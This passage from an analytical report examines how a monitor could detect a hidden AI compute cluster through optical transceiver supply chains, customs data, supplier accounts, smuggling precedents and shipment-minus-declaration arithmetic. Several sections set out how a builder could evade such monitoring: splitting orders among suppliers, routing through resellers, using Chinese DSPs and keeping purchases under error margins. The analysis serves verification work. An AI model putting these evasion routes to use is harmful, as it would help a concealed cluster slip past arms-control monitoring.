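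Even complete laser records would give a poor count of modules. Suppose half of the 42 million fast modules shipped in 2025 were 400G and half 800G. They would have needed about 250 million lasers at one per 100 Gbit/s lane, but only 63 million if each laser served four lanes. A monitor who doesn't know the mix of designs could therefore miscount modules by a factor of four. The count would also miss many short-range multimode modules, because they use a different kind of laser, made of gallium arsenide.

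A laser maker normally knows which module maker buys its lasers but not which data center will use them. Nvidia, Google and Meta are exceptions, since TrendForce reports that they reserve capacity directly with laser suppliers, but a monitor could already anticipate demand from such large, well-known buyers.

### Indium phosphide wafers and indium

Laser makers grow their chips on thin wafers of indium phosphide, called substrates. Three companies make about 90% of them. Sumitomo Electric and the American company AXT together make almost 80%, and JX Advanced Metals makes about 10%, according to *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, a June 2026 Reuters report by Chen and Mo. Global Semi Research gives similar shares of 36% for AXT, 42% for Sumitomo and 13% for JX.

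China has more influence here than these names suggest. AXT manufactures most of its substrates there, and China produces 70% of the world's indium. Since February 2025, the Chinese government has required export permits for indium phosphide. AXT's Chinese subsidiary received its first permits only in June 2025 and still had a large backlog in May 2026. The average price of a 6-inch wafer has risen 250% to $5,000 since the controls began.

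Chinese wafer makers are expanding as well. Yunnan Germanium is raising its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year, mainly for cheaper transceivers and telecom parts, according to TrendForce's *ZJ Innolight Debuts on HKEX in Record IPO* (2026). Chen and Mo report that exports from the new producers are likely to stay limited even if officials approve them.

The permits presumably give the Chinese government a good record of where exported wafers go first. Other governments would need China to share that record, and it would not cover wafers that stay in China. It would also identify only the laser maker. Coherent makes finished modules too and may know which data center they go to, but a firm that sells only lasers is at least two sales away from the data center.

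The number of wafers is too small for a useful estimate. Under the assumptions in the first table, the lasers for 100,000 H100s come from at most about 130 wafers, which would cost roughly $670,000 at the current price. Different assumptions about laser size or the share of lasers that work could change the wafer count severalfold. Indium itself is even less useful to count, because most of it goes into transparent coatings for flat screens.

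### Shortages and supply deals

Demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded its production capacity by roughly 30% in 2025, so the company had to divide its output among key customers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). An analyst at SemiAnalysis told Chen and Mo that by June 2026 Lumentum had sold out through 2028 despite quadrupling its output.

In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $4 billion in Coherent and Lumentum, $2 billion in each, as Optics & Photonics News' *Nvidia Invests US$4 Billion in Photonic Technology* explains. The press often describes the $4 billion as a commitment to secure supply, but Nvidia's purchase commitments are separate. NVIDIA (2026) describes its commitment to Coherent only as "multibillion-dollar" and says that it also includes rights to future capacity. A monitor therefore can't convert the $4 billion into a number of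 lasers or modules.

Suppliers are adding capacity for both wafers and modules. Coherent is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas in 2026 and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. Over three years, Innolight plans to add capacity for 50 million high-end modules a year. By comparison, all makers together shipped about 42 million modules of 400G or faster in 2025.

Analysts differ on which component is scarcest. TrendForce names indium phosphide substrates as the main limit on growth. Cignal AI thinks module assembly would be the hardest step to expand if the United States banned new Chinese modules. Both can be right, because Chinese firms do so much of the assembly.

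A shortage helps a monitor notice new buyers. When suppliers reserve their output for established customers, a newcomer who wants 300,000 modules has to negotiate for them, and several people will remember the request. But a shortage also makes orders a less reliable measure of real demand. Global Semi Research reports that laser makers and other buyers have signed supply agreements for more indium phosphide than they use. A monitor should therefore count deliveries instead of orders.

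It is unclear how long this will last. DIGITIMES (2026) reported in March that Broadcom expected the capacity problems in optical supply to ease by 2027, but Lumentum's order book suggests that lasers will remain scarce for longer.

### Where to count and where to trace

To know how many modules exist, a monitor needs a component that is made by few suppliers and used in a stable number per module. Finding the buyer requires a supplier who knows the customer.

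| Component | Concentration | Visibility of the end user | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished modules | Medium: three firms have about 65% | High, unless the customer resells | High: many makers sell compatible modules |
| Switches and ASICs | High: probably four main chip makers outside China | High for Nvidia's switches, mixed for Broadcom's chips | Medium: a builder can choose another vendor or network type |
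| DSPs | Very high: two main firms | Low | Medium: linear-drive and co-packaged optics need none |
| Lasers | Medium: seven firms have about three quarters | Low, except for a few very large buyers | Medium: module makers can change laser type |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Very high: three firms have about 90% | Very low | Low: only some short-range modules do without |

DSPs are probably the best component to count. Counting those from two American firms could cover most of the world's fast modules, regardless of who assembles or brands them. Wafer supply is about as concentrated, but the number of modules per wafer is too uncertain for a reliable count.

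The main argument against counting DSPs is that the method is becoming less complete. It misses linear-drive modules, co-packaged switches and any DSPs that Nvidia makes for itself. It would also miss modules with Chinese-designed DSPs, which a state preparing a hidden cluster could favor. The monitor would have to count each of these separately, and a builder who knew about the method could choose one to evade it.

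Finished modules are the better choice for tracing. Their makers know who placed each order, which model the customer wanted and usually where to deliver it. The model can show whether a module is for a server or a switch. Nvidia's switch records may be just as good, but they help only if the builder buys from Nvidia.

Tracing modules has serious weaknesses, though. The makers most likely to supply a hidden cluster may be small firms that the monitor doesn't cover, or Chinese firms that won't share their records. Modules are also small and fit any switch with the right slot, so a trading company can easily resell them.

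The two methods work better together. Suppose Broadcom and Marvell deliver 5 million DSPs to a module maker in a year. The maker reports selling 4.5 million modules and having 200,000 DSPs in stock or scrapped. The remaining 300,000 could have gone into modules whose sale the maker never reported, and they would be enough for the cluster of 100,000 H100s. But the gap is only 6% of deliveries, so careless records of stock and scrap could also explain it. The monitor would have to check the maker's warehouse before accusing anyone.

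## Reading customs data and supplier accounts

A monitor can check delivery records against a warehouse's contents only if it has a cooperative supplier or a legal right to inspect. Without either, it can still use customs statistics and the accounts of listed companies. Anyone can get these, sometimes for a fee, but both group goods so broadly that fast transceivers are hard to pick out.

### The code on the customs form

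Nearly every country classifies traded goods by the Harmonized System, a list of more than 5,000 product groups with six-digit codes. The first four digits are the heading, and heading 8517 covers telephones and other equipment for sending and receiving data. Countries can add their own digits after the sixth, so trade figures are comparable between countries at the six-digit level but usually not at more detailed levels.

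U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of optical transceivers from China* (2018) puts a 10G transceiver under 8517.62.0050. The first six digits cover machines that receive, convert and transmit data, "including switching and routing apparatus", so transceivers share a six-digit code with the switches they plug into and with home routers. *Information for ruling 600008976* (2023), from Britain's tax authority, HMRC, puts a device for steering wavelengths in telecom networks under that six-digit code too.

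The extra national digits are of limited help. *The tariff classification of small form-factor pluggable transceivers from China* (2018), issued by the same agency four months after the first American ruling, put pluggable transceivers from Cisco under a different code, 8517.62.0090. A monitor who followed only one of the two codes could mistake a change of code for a change in trade. The British code ends in four zeros and the EU's eight-digit version in two, so neither adds detail.

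China's tariff is more useful because it has a separate line for laser transceiver modules in optical communications equipment. China classifies these modules as parts under heading 8517, outside 8517.62, so the same module can leave China under one six-digit code and enter the United States under another. The line also covers modules of every speed.

Importers and officials sometimes disagree about which tariff code applies to a product. After an importer protested, the headquarters of U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled in *Application for Further Review of Protest No. 5501-21-105519* (2025) that optical protection switch modules belong under 8517.69. Some wrong codes are therefore honest mistakes, so a wrong code alone is poor evidence of concealment.

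### What weight and value can add

Customs statistics usually give a shipment's weight as well as its value. This helps identify transceivers, which are worth far more per kilogram than most other goods under the same code. Suppose an 800G module costs $500 and weighs 100 grams, while a home router costs $40 and weighs 500 grams. The module is worth $5,000 per kilogram and the router $80.

If a country imports 500 tonnes of these two products in a month for $60 million, the modules must weigh x kilograms, where

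5,000x + 80(500,000 − x) = 60,000,000.

The answer is about 4,100 kilograms, or 41,000 modules. They make up less than 1% of the weight and a third of the value.

The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the routers were worth $100 per kilogram instead of $80, the same figures would imply only 20,000 modules. Data-center switches cause a larger error. A fast switch that costs $50,000 and weighs 25 kilograms is worth $2,000 per kilogram, so about 420 of them could account for the same total with no transceivers. The monitor avoids both problems by using the Chinese customs line for transceivers, where the average value per module also gives a hint of the speed.

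A sudden change on one trade route can be informative even when the customs code is broad. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia began accelerating right after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to 3DTested's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. But the codes for these systems cover both AI servers and cheap laptops, and Malaysia was also building its own data centers.

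### Three kinds of trade records

UN Comtrade collects the trade statistics that governments report. China's customs service publishes more detailed monthly figures. Commercial databases such as ImportGenius sell records of individual shipments, which they compile from shipping documents (bills of lading) and customs declarations.

| | UN Comtrade | Chinese customs statistics | Commercial shipment databases |
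|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months, sometimes over a year | Under a month | Days to months, depending on the country |
| Finest detail | Six-digit code and pair of countries | Eight-digit code, trading partner and province | Single shipments, often with company names and product descriptions |
| Main gap | Taiwan doesn't report | Sales within China | Many countries, and air cargo to the United States |
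| Secrecy | No company names | No company names | Some companies have their names withheld |

Province-level export data can partly make up for the missing exporter names. Innolight's main Chinese factories are in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, and Eoptolink's are in Chengdu, in Sichuan, so a jump in transceiver exports from Sichuan is probably Eoptolink's. However, the data assigns exports to the province where the exporter is registered, so goods exported through a trading company registered in another province are counted there instead.

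Among these sources, only shipment records can lead to a buyer. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets NVIDIA GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) found records of a Vietnamese company sending Nvidia A100s in batches of 8 and 16 to a company in Hong Kong in 2024. Corporate filings and press reports then linked both companies to electronics businesses in mainland China.

Such a search depends on what the shipper wrote. If the form had described the goods as "network equipment", the investigators would have found little. The gap in American air cargo records also matters more for transceivers than for most goods, because at $5,000 per kilogram they are nearly always worth shipping by air.

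### Modules that cross several borders

Chinese makers now assemble many of their modules abroad. Innolight and Eoptolink have factories in Thailand, and Eoptolink opened the second phase of its plant there in 2025, according to Quartr's *Eoptolink Technology (300502) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). A Wuhan company makes high-speed transceivers in Penang, Malaysia. Modules from these plants appear in Thai or Malaysian export figures, so a monitor who used only Chinese data would miss them.

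Adding the countries' exports together causes the opposite error. If a Chinese factory sends $40 million of components to Thailand, and the Thai plant exports $100 million of finished modules, the two records add up to $140 million for $100 million of modules. If the modules pass through a warehouse in Hong Kong or Singapore, their full value can be counted again.

A single module can move between countries twice before it is finished. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of transceiver modules* (2025) covers an 800G module from the Chinese company Accelink. Accelink makes the main circuit board, including the DSP, in the United States and sends it to China, where workers attach the laser and other optical parts. The board then returns to the United States for its housing, software and final tests.

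The officials ruled that the module counts as American for marking purposes because the circuit board gives the module its character. The records would show an unfinished board that left the country and came back, so a monitor who searched American imports for finished 800G modules of Chinese origin would miss this one.

### What the module makers publish

Zhongji Innolight gives unusually good figures. According to its *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), the record of a call with investors, it sold 21.09 million modules in 2025, 18 million of them outside China, and its revenue was RMB 38.24 billion. Most of the modules were 800G and 400G, with a small number of 1.6T.

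Revenue figures can understate how many modules a supplier sells domestically. Quartr's *Zhongji Innolight Co. (300308) Q4 2025 earnings summary* puts overseas revenue at RMB 34.64 billion, or 90.6% of the total. Domestic sales made up the other 9.4% of revenue but 15% of the modules sold, or about 3.1 million. The average module sold for about RMB 1,200 in China and RMB 1,900 abroad. A monitor who assumed equal prices would therefore miss about a third of the modules sold to buyers in China, which matter most if the hidden cluster is there.

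Goods recorded as "overseas" sales in these accounts don't always end up in the country of sale. Fortune (2025) reported that about 18% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers who used Singapore as their billing location, but shipments to Singapore accounted for only 1 to 2%. A Chinese cloud company can likewise buy modules through a foreign subsidiary.

Eoptolink earned RMB 24.84 billion in 2025, 96% of it abroad. At Innolight's average price, that would be about 14 million modules. The true number could easily differ by a few million because the two companies sell different mixes of speeds.

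Accounts are much less useful for finding a particular customer. The share of Innolight's revenue from its five largest customers rose to 81.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zhitong Finance's *Zhongji Xuchuang (03308) will sell 54.5 million shares globally* (2026). The largest paid RMB 9.2 billion in 2025, and the next four averaged about RMB 5 billion. The 300,000 modules for a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about RMB 1.1 billion at $500 each, so their buyer would not stand out among the smaller customers.

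The order would not stand out as a jump in sales either. Innolight's revenue was RMB 19.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the broker analysts Hou and Yao (2026). The Standard's *Zhongji Innolights H1 2026 net profit surges 24 times* (2026) gives RMB 41.78 billion for the first half, so second-quarter revenue was about RMB 22.3 billion. Ordinary growth between the two quarters, about RMB 2.8 billion, was more than twice the value of the whole order.

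Nvidia's accounts combine products that a monitor would want to separate. Its networking revenue more than doubled in the quarter to October 2025, but Eberly's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* explains that this category includes NVLink, Ethernet and InfiniBand. NVLink mostly runs over copper inside racks, so its growth is weak evidence of demand for optics. A year later, the company's Compute & Networking segment had revenue of $106 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), but that figure also includes accelerators.

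The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue in that quarter, and all other customers for $47.5 billion. A hidden buyer would be in the second group, and revenue from that group has almost tripled in a year.

### From revenue to accelerators

Innolight's 2025 accounts allow a complete estimate of how many accelerators its modules could connect. The broker report *AI 高景气继续推动业绩增长，1.6T 出货进展顺利* (He, 2026) puts transceivers at 97.95% of revenue, or RMB 37.5 billion (about $5.2 billion at 7.2 yuan to the dollar). The estimate has very little error up to this step.

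The next step is to estimate the number of modules sold from revenue. A monitor who had only Innolight's revenue and assumed a price of $500 per module would get 10.4 million modules, half the number Innolight reports, because the average price was about $250. A monitor should expect an error of this size for a supplier that doesn't publish unit sales.

The number of 800G modules is harder to estimate. If they cost $500 each and all the others were 400G modules at $200, an average price of $250 implies 3.3 million 800G modules. If the prices were $400 and $150, the number is 8.2 million. The total bandwidth depends much less on these prices. Counting each 400G module as half an 800G module gives the equivalent of 12.2 million 800G modules in the first case and 14.6 million in the second. Any modules slower than 400G would lower both figures.

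The monitor then has to guess how much of this went into AI back-end networks. Half to four fifths seems reasonable, given the market figures discussed earlier. Finally, the number of modules per accelerator depends on the chip and the network. An H100 in a two-tier network needs the equivalent of two 800G modules, and a GB300 in a three-tier network needs six, counting both ends of every link.

| Step | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
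|---|---|---|---|
| Modules sold | 21.1 million | 21.1 million | 21.1 million |
| Equivalent 800G modules | 12.2 million | 13.4 million | 14.6 million |
| Share in AI back-end networks | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| 800G modules per accelerator | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Accelerators connected | 1.0 million | 2.2 million | 5.8 million |

The highest estimate is nearly six times the lowest, and uncertainty about chips and network design contributes a factor of three. Knowing which accelerators were on sale that year would reduce this uncertainty, but better supplier accounts would not. Nvidia mostly sold chips newer than the H100 in 2025, so the high estimate is unlikely.

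The table also leaves out some effects that would be hard to estimate. A customer may keep modules in a warehouse for months or use them as spares. Google's TPUs need fewer modules than the table allows for, and Huawei's CloudMatrix needs many more.

### How well such records have exposed smuggled chips

Investigators have used the same kinds of records to look for AI chips that reached China despite American export controls. The most recent large effort is by C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. It searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs in Southeast Asian trade data. These shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between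 2023 and 2025.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The 50 shipments C4ADS found were worth about as much as 540 H100s at $25,000 per chip, or less than 0.1% of that estimate. C4ADS considers its figures almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips that the documents named and its procurement records covered just over six months.

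Epoch's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One half of the method starts with known cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. The other half multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each is likely to sell. The two halves give medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which is some reassurance, though both rely heavily on press reports.

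Nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumes a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%. If the share were 10%, the real total would be ten times the known total. If it were 80%, the real total would be a quarter larger than the known total.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the known total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS, citing press reports, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025, while Epoch quotes reporting that counts from the company's founding in 2023.

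Megaspeed is the more useful precedent for a monitor. It imported at least 136,000 GPUs but could account for only about 86,000 when Nvidia inspected its sites. The import records alone showed a large buyer with a plausible business. The gap of about 50,000 appeared only when someone compared those records with the machines on site. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since the missing GPUs may have been in storage or elsewhere, and Epoch treats the case as weaker evidence than an indictment.

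*Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) describes how Bloomberg used trade records from ImportGenius and a second firm to trace chips to a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. Fortune (2026) reports another case, in which American prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake real-estate company in Florida and sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Neither company's stated business involved AI chips, and a monitor could search transceiver records for the same kind of mismatch.

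### Why transceivers would be harder to trace

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists a contract for a medical AI system at Peking University that includes an Nvidia QM9700, the 64-port InfiniBand switch common in H100 clusters. So public tenders sometimes name the switch model. But the university bought the switch in a single lot with storage equipment and a Huawei server, and a secret program probably wouldn't publish its tenders.

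Modules are much easier to move than chips. At 100 grams each, the 300,000 modules for 100,000 H100s weigh 30 tonnes without packaging. The GPUs would arrive in 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, or about 1,600 tonnes in total. The modules would cost around $150 million, compared with $2.5 billion for the chips, so a smuggler could split them into many shipments too small to attract attention.

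Ordinary transceivers also face far fewer restrictions than chips, and enforcement is weaker. Much of what Epoch knows about smuggled chips comes from people whose job or profit depended on the export controls: prosecutors, Nvidia's inspectors and gray-market dealers who talked to reporters. Dealers don't charge a contraband premium for ordinary transceivers, and manufacturers don't visit data centers to count them. Epoch's 25% would probably be much too optimistic for transceivers.

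Transceivers are lightly regulated, and a buyer who breaks no rule has little reason to set up a front company or describe the goods falsely. Existing records of transceiver trade are therefore probably more accurate than those for restricted chips. An agreement that made these purchases suspicious would give buyers a reason to hide them. A monitor should collect a few years of shipment records before such an agreement takes effect, so that it has a baseline for identifying new trading companies and unusual routes.

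## Testing whether a hidden cluster would show in world shipments

A monitor who cannot trace a hidden buyer might still detect the purchase, because world shipments of optical modules would exceed what the known buyers install. This works only if the cluster is large compared with the errors in the monitor's figures, and so far those errors are very large. Published estimates of fast-module shipments for 2026 differ by about ten times the number of modules that a cluster of a million accelerators would need.

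### How many fast modules the world buys

TrendForce expected worldwide shipments of transceivers at 800G or faster to reach 24 million in 2025 and nearly 63 million in 2026, according to LEDinside's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025). For 2024, LEDinside gives only TrendForce's estimate that these made up 19.5% of all transceiver shipments. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) puts shipments at all speeds at 26.5 million in 2023 and over 92 million in 2026. If the total grew by the same percentage each year, it was about 40 million in 2024, and about 8 million of those were 800G or faster.

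Cignal AI's total of 42 million for 2025 covers modules of 400G and faster, excluding long-distance coherent ones. The total was split between 400G and 800G, so about 21 million were 800G if the split was even. In June 2026, Cignal AI expected 800G shipments to more than double during the year and 1.6T shipments to exceed 10 million. Assuming the even split, 800G and 1.6T shipments would total more than 52 million in 2026.

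The bank Goldman Sachs gives the highest figures. In September 2026 the bank predicted 78 million modules of 800G or faster in 2026, 144 million in 2027 and 171 million in 2028, as reported in Cailianshe's *高盛大幅上调光模块市场预测* (2026). It calls the 2026 figure a 166% increase, which implies about 29 million in 2025.

In its latest forecast, TrendForce expects revenue from plug-in modules for AI networks to grow by 76% in 2027 and shipments to grow more slowly, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：預估2027年AI網通與互連產值將達2,798億美元*. Growth of less than 76% from 63 million modules would give fewer than 111 million. TrendForce has probably raised the 63 million figure since, because the new forecast implies revenue of about $48 billion in 2026, and in April TrendForce expected only $26 billion for what appear to be much the same products.

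| Year | Cignal AI | TrendForce | Goldman Sachs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | About 8 million | – |
| 2025 | About 21 million | 24 million | 29 million |
| 2026 | Over 52 million | Nearly 63 million | 78 million |
| 2027 | – | Under 111 million | 144 million |

Definitions explain some of the disagreement. Goldman counts 548 million modules of all speeds in 2026, six times TrendForce's total, so it must include many slow modules that TrendForce leaves out. That difference should matter little at 800G and above. But Goldman forecasts 33 million 1.6T modules in 2026, while Cignal AI says only that the number will exceed 10 million, and definitions seem unlikely to explain a gap that large.

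The forecasts also change quickly. In January 2026, Cignal AI expected just over 5 million 1.6T modules for the year, and by June it expected twice as many. TrendForce forecast in February 2025 that suppliers would ship about 32 million modules of 400G or faster that year, according to I-Connect007, but Cignal AI later counted 42 million.

Estimates for 2027 are even less settled. 卜 reports in *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈* that Goldman raised its figure by 39%, or about 40 million modules, to 144 million after visiting 15 Chinese optics companies. The companies' own demand estimates for 800G and 1.6T modules ranged from 130 million to 200 million. Several warned that shortages of DSPs, lasers and circuit boards could keep shipments below demand, so actual shipments may fall short of Goldman's figure. For 1.6T modules alone, Goldman expects 71 million in 2027, while 聯合新聞網's *AI 高速傳輸需求強勁*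 gives a market estimate of 90 million.

### Three clusters compared with the total

The test uses hypothetical hidden clusters of 10,000, 100,000 and a million H100s, each connected in a three-tier fat tree with 2.5 switch-end 800G modules per accelerator. A three-tier fat tree of 128-port switches can't connect a million accelerators, so the largest cluster would be two networks of half a million each. The table uses TrendForce's figures up to 2026 and Goldman's for 2027.

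| Accelerators | Modules | Share of 2024 shipments | Share of 2025 | Share of 2026 | Share of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 3% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 million | 31% | 10% | 4% | 1.7% |

In 2024 the largest cluster would have taken nearly a third of the world's supply, and every module maker would have known about it. In 2026 it would need 4%. Analysts' estimates of world shipments for that year range from 52 million to 78 million modules. The 26 million difference is enough to supply ten clusters of a million accelerators each, or a hundred clusters of 100,000.

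Server-end modules would raise these shares only modestly. If the builder used Nvidia's two-port 800G modules there, each accelerator would need another half a module, and the shares would rise by a fifth.

Comparing the orders with individual manufacturers' output shows more clearly how small they are. Applied Optoelectronics (AOI), a mid-sized American manufacturer, is on track to have capacity for more than 500,000 800G and 1.6T modules a month by the end of 2026, according to Ximen's *From 800G to 1.6T*, a post on AOI's own site. At that rate, AOI could supply the 10,000-accelerator cluster in a day and a half, the 100,000-accelerator cluster in about two weeks, and the largest cluster in five months. Innolight sold 21 million modules of all speeds in 2025, so the 250,000 modules for the 100,000-accelerator cluster equal about four days of its sales.

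### Looking at one month, one supplier or one country

A monitor can make a purchase look larger by comparing it with a smaller part of the market, such as one month's shipments. TrendForce's figure of 63 million modules for 2026 averages about 5.25 million a month. If the builder of the 100,000-accelerator cluster received the whole order in one month, it would be nearly 5% of that month's shipments.

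But shipments that grow 2.6-fold in a year rise by about 8% a month. That is more than 400,000 modules, so ordinary growth would hide the order. Growth is also uneven. Cignal AI counted just over 10 million modules of 400G or faster in the third quarter of 2025 and almost 20 million in the first quarter of 2026. The million-accelerator cluster would take almost half of a month's supply if its modules all arrived at once, but the builder could spread the deliveries over a year and take 4% of each month's supply.

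Data from a single supplier helps more, but only if the supplier is small. An order for 250,000 modules is about 4% of AOI's planned annual capacity, but it would be a quarter of annual output for a firm that makes a million modules a year. A careful builder would split the order among several suppliers, and shortages have made that look more normal. Cloud companies that used to buy from two or three optical suppliers now buy from five to seven, according to the research firm LightCounting in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained* (2026). If six suppliers shared the order evenly, each would supply about 42,000 modules, or two and a half days of AOI's planned capacity.

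Narrowing the search to one country can help the most. If a country normally imports 50,000 fast modules a year, a monitor with suitable customs data would almost certainly notice a purchase of 250,000, five times the usual annual total. In China the same purchase would be too small to notice. The companies that Goldman visited expect Chinese demand to exceed 50 million modules, mostly 800G and 400G, so the purchase would be less than 0.5% of that demand.

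Even a very large jump in shipments to a small country can have an innocent cause, such as a single new commercial data center. Reuters reports that some of these need millions of transceivers. The monitor would still know which country to investigate, and could ask whether anyone had declared such a site there.

### Subtracting what owners declare

Suppose an agreement obliges owners to report the modules they buy. The monitor then no longer has to judge whether the world total looks normal and can subtract the reported purchases from it:

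unexplained modules = modules shipped − modules declared − growth in stocks.

Only shipments that the declarations don't account for need an explanation. The declarations have to include ordinary cloud data centers and other legitimate users of fast modules, or their purchases would also be unaccounted for.

Take the 63 million modules of 2026, and assume that suppliers report every one of them and that stocks don't change. Assume also that the declared total may be wrong by 3% in either direction because of lost paperwork, spares and double entries. The monitor then has to accept a remainder of up to

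0.03 × 63 million = 1.89 million modules

as possible error. At 2.5 modules each, that is enough for 756,000 accelerators. The smallest cluster the method could find is therefore about 760,000 accelerators. It could find the cluster of a million and would miss the cluster of 100,000.

That minimum assumes the declarations are accurate. If owners have declared 3% too many modules, a hidden cluster of 756,000 accelerators would exactly offset the error and leave no remainder. A hidden cluster would have to be about twice as large to guarantee a remainder above 1.89 million, whichever way the errors went.

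The method hardly works without reports from suppliers. Market estimates for 2026 leave total shipments uncertain by about 13 million modules in either direction, enough for 5.2 million accelerators. Even perfect declarations from every owner wouldn't remove that uncertainty, so a monitor who could obtain only one improvement should ask for complete supplier reports rather than more precise declarations.

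The monitor needs reports from every supplier. If suppliers that make 1% of the world's fast modules don't report, the count misses 630,000 modules, enough for about 250,000 accelerators. Cignal AI's survey of optical components covers 40 companies, some of which sell to each other. When Innolight makes a module that Nvidia resells, both may report it, and the monitor has to count it only once.

How much the 3% error matters depends on why the declarations are wrong. If each of 100 equally large owners makes an independent error of about 3%, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by only 0.3%, or about 76,000 accelerators. The test might then detect the cluster of 100,000. With five equally large owners, the typical error is 1.3%, or about 340,000 accelerators. The real market is closer to the second case, because a few cloud companies buy so much of the output. Errors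 that everyone makes in the same direction, such as leaving out spares, don't cancel.

Modules in transit or in storage could cause a larger error than the declarations. If a module spends a month between the factory and the rack, and monthly shipments rise 2.6-fold over the year, the number of uninstalled modules grows by about 5 million between January and December. If owners declared only installed modules, these extra modules would look like two million hidden accelerators. According to 卜, managers at the companies Goldman visited said that customers were deploying every module shipped and not stockpiling any. But the managers have an interest in telling investors this, and they can't know what all their customers have in storage.

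Owners also need to declare their modules directly, because a monitor who estimates them from the number of accelerators can miss a hidden cluster if the ratio is wrong, as in the earlier example with co-packaged switches. LEDinside cites TrendForce's projection that nearly 4 million Google TPUs will ship in 2026 and need more than 6 million fast modules. A monitor who applied the H100 ratio would expect them to need 10 million, and a hidden cluster of 1.6 million accelerators could use the 4 million difference.

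### Why the floor rises every year

The smallest cluster that the subtraction can find is proportional to the size of the market:

smallest cluster = error rate × modules shipped / 2.5.

If the error rate stays at 3%, the floor grows as fast as legitimate demand. Based on Goldman's series, which is higher than TrendForce's, the floor rises from about 350,000 accelerators in 2025 to 940,000 in 2026, 1.7 million in 2027 and 2.1 million in 2028. To find a cluster of 100,000, the monitor would need an error rate of 0.4% with TrendForce's 2026 total and less than 0.2% with Goldman's 2027 total, and company inventories are rarely that accurate.

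According to Lightwave, LightCounting expects slower growth from 2027 to 2031 and thought the market might be flat for a quarter or two late in 2026. Slower growth would make the floor rise more slowly but wouldn't lower it. Suppliers are preparing for faster growth. Innolight plans to add capacity for 50 million modules a year, which alone would raise the floor by 600,000 accelerators if the company used all of it.

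Matching shipments to purchases separately for each module speed would help, provided both suppliers and owners reported speeds correctly. Goldman expects shipments of 800G modules to level off at about 49 million a year in 2027 and 2028, because buyers are moving to 1.6T and 3.2T. With a 3% error at that speed, the smallest detectable cluster using 800G modules would stay just under 600,000 accelerators. A builder with newer accelerators would buy 1.6T modules instead. If each accelerator had 800 Gbit/s and needed 2.5 of the 1.6T modules in a three-tier network, the smallest detectable cluster would have about 390,000 accelerators in 2026 and 860,000 in 2027.

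Co-packaged switches will make it harder to predict module demand from declared accelerators. Goldman expects suppliers to ship 10,000 of these switches in 2026 and 92,000 in 2027. If each switch replaces about seventy 1.6T modules, the 2027 shipments would replace more than 6 million modules. That is over 4% of Goldman's module total for that year and exceeds the assumed 3% error.

Growth in world shipments also makes it easier to hide purchases spread over several years. Someone who bought 625,000 modules a year from 2025 to 2028 would stay under the 3% margin every year and end up with 2.5 million, enough for a million accelerators. Adding up the four years' remainders wouldn't reveal the purchases, because the margins for 2027 and 2028, at 4.3 and 5.1 million modules, are each larger than the four-year total.

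## Using failures and replacement orders to find a running cluster

Once a cluster is running, some of its transceivers will break, and the owner may have to order more. A monitor who missed the first purchase could look for these smaller orders. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators probably needs 1,000 to 5,000 replacement modules a year, which is few enough for a careful owner to buy them all in advance.

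### Which failures use up a module

Reports of network failures often mix events that require a new part with events that don't. In a link flap, a link drops and comes back by itself, sometimes within milliseconds. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes a simulation of a 64,000-node cluster with ten flaps a minute, a worst case that Nvidia's engineers estimated from real clusters. That rate would produce over five million flaps a year, far more than the number of modules in such a network, so hardly any of them could require a replacement module.

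OpenAI and Microsoft leave flapping links between switches in service, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026). Their network spreads traffic over many paths and drops any path that loses data, so technicians repair these links at low priority. In one training run on 50,000 GPUs, a transceiver in a leaf switch briefly failed and took down four links. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered, and nobody had to remove a server from the run. In another run, on 75,000 GPUs, switches failed four times, and a restart fixed the problem each time.

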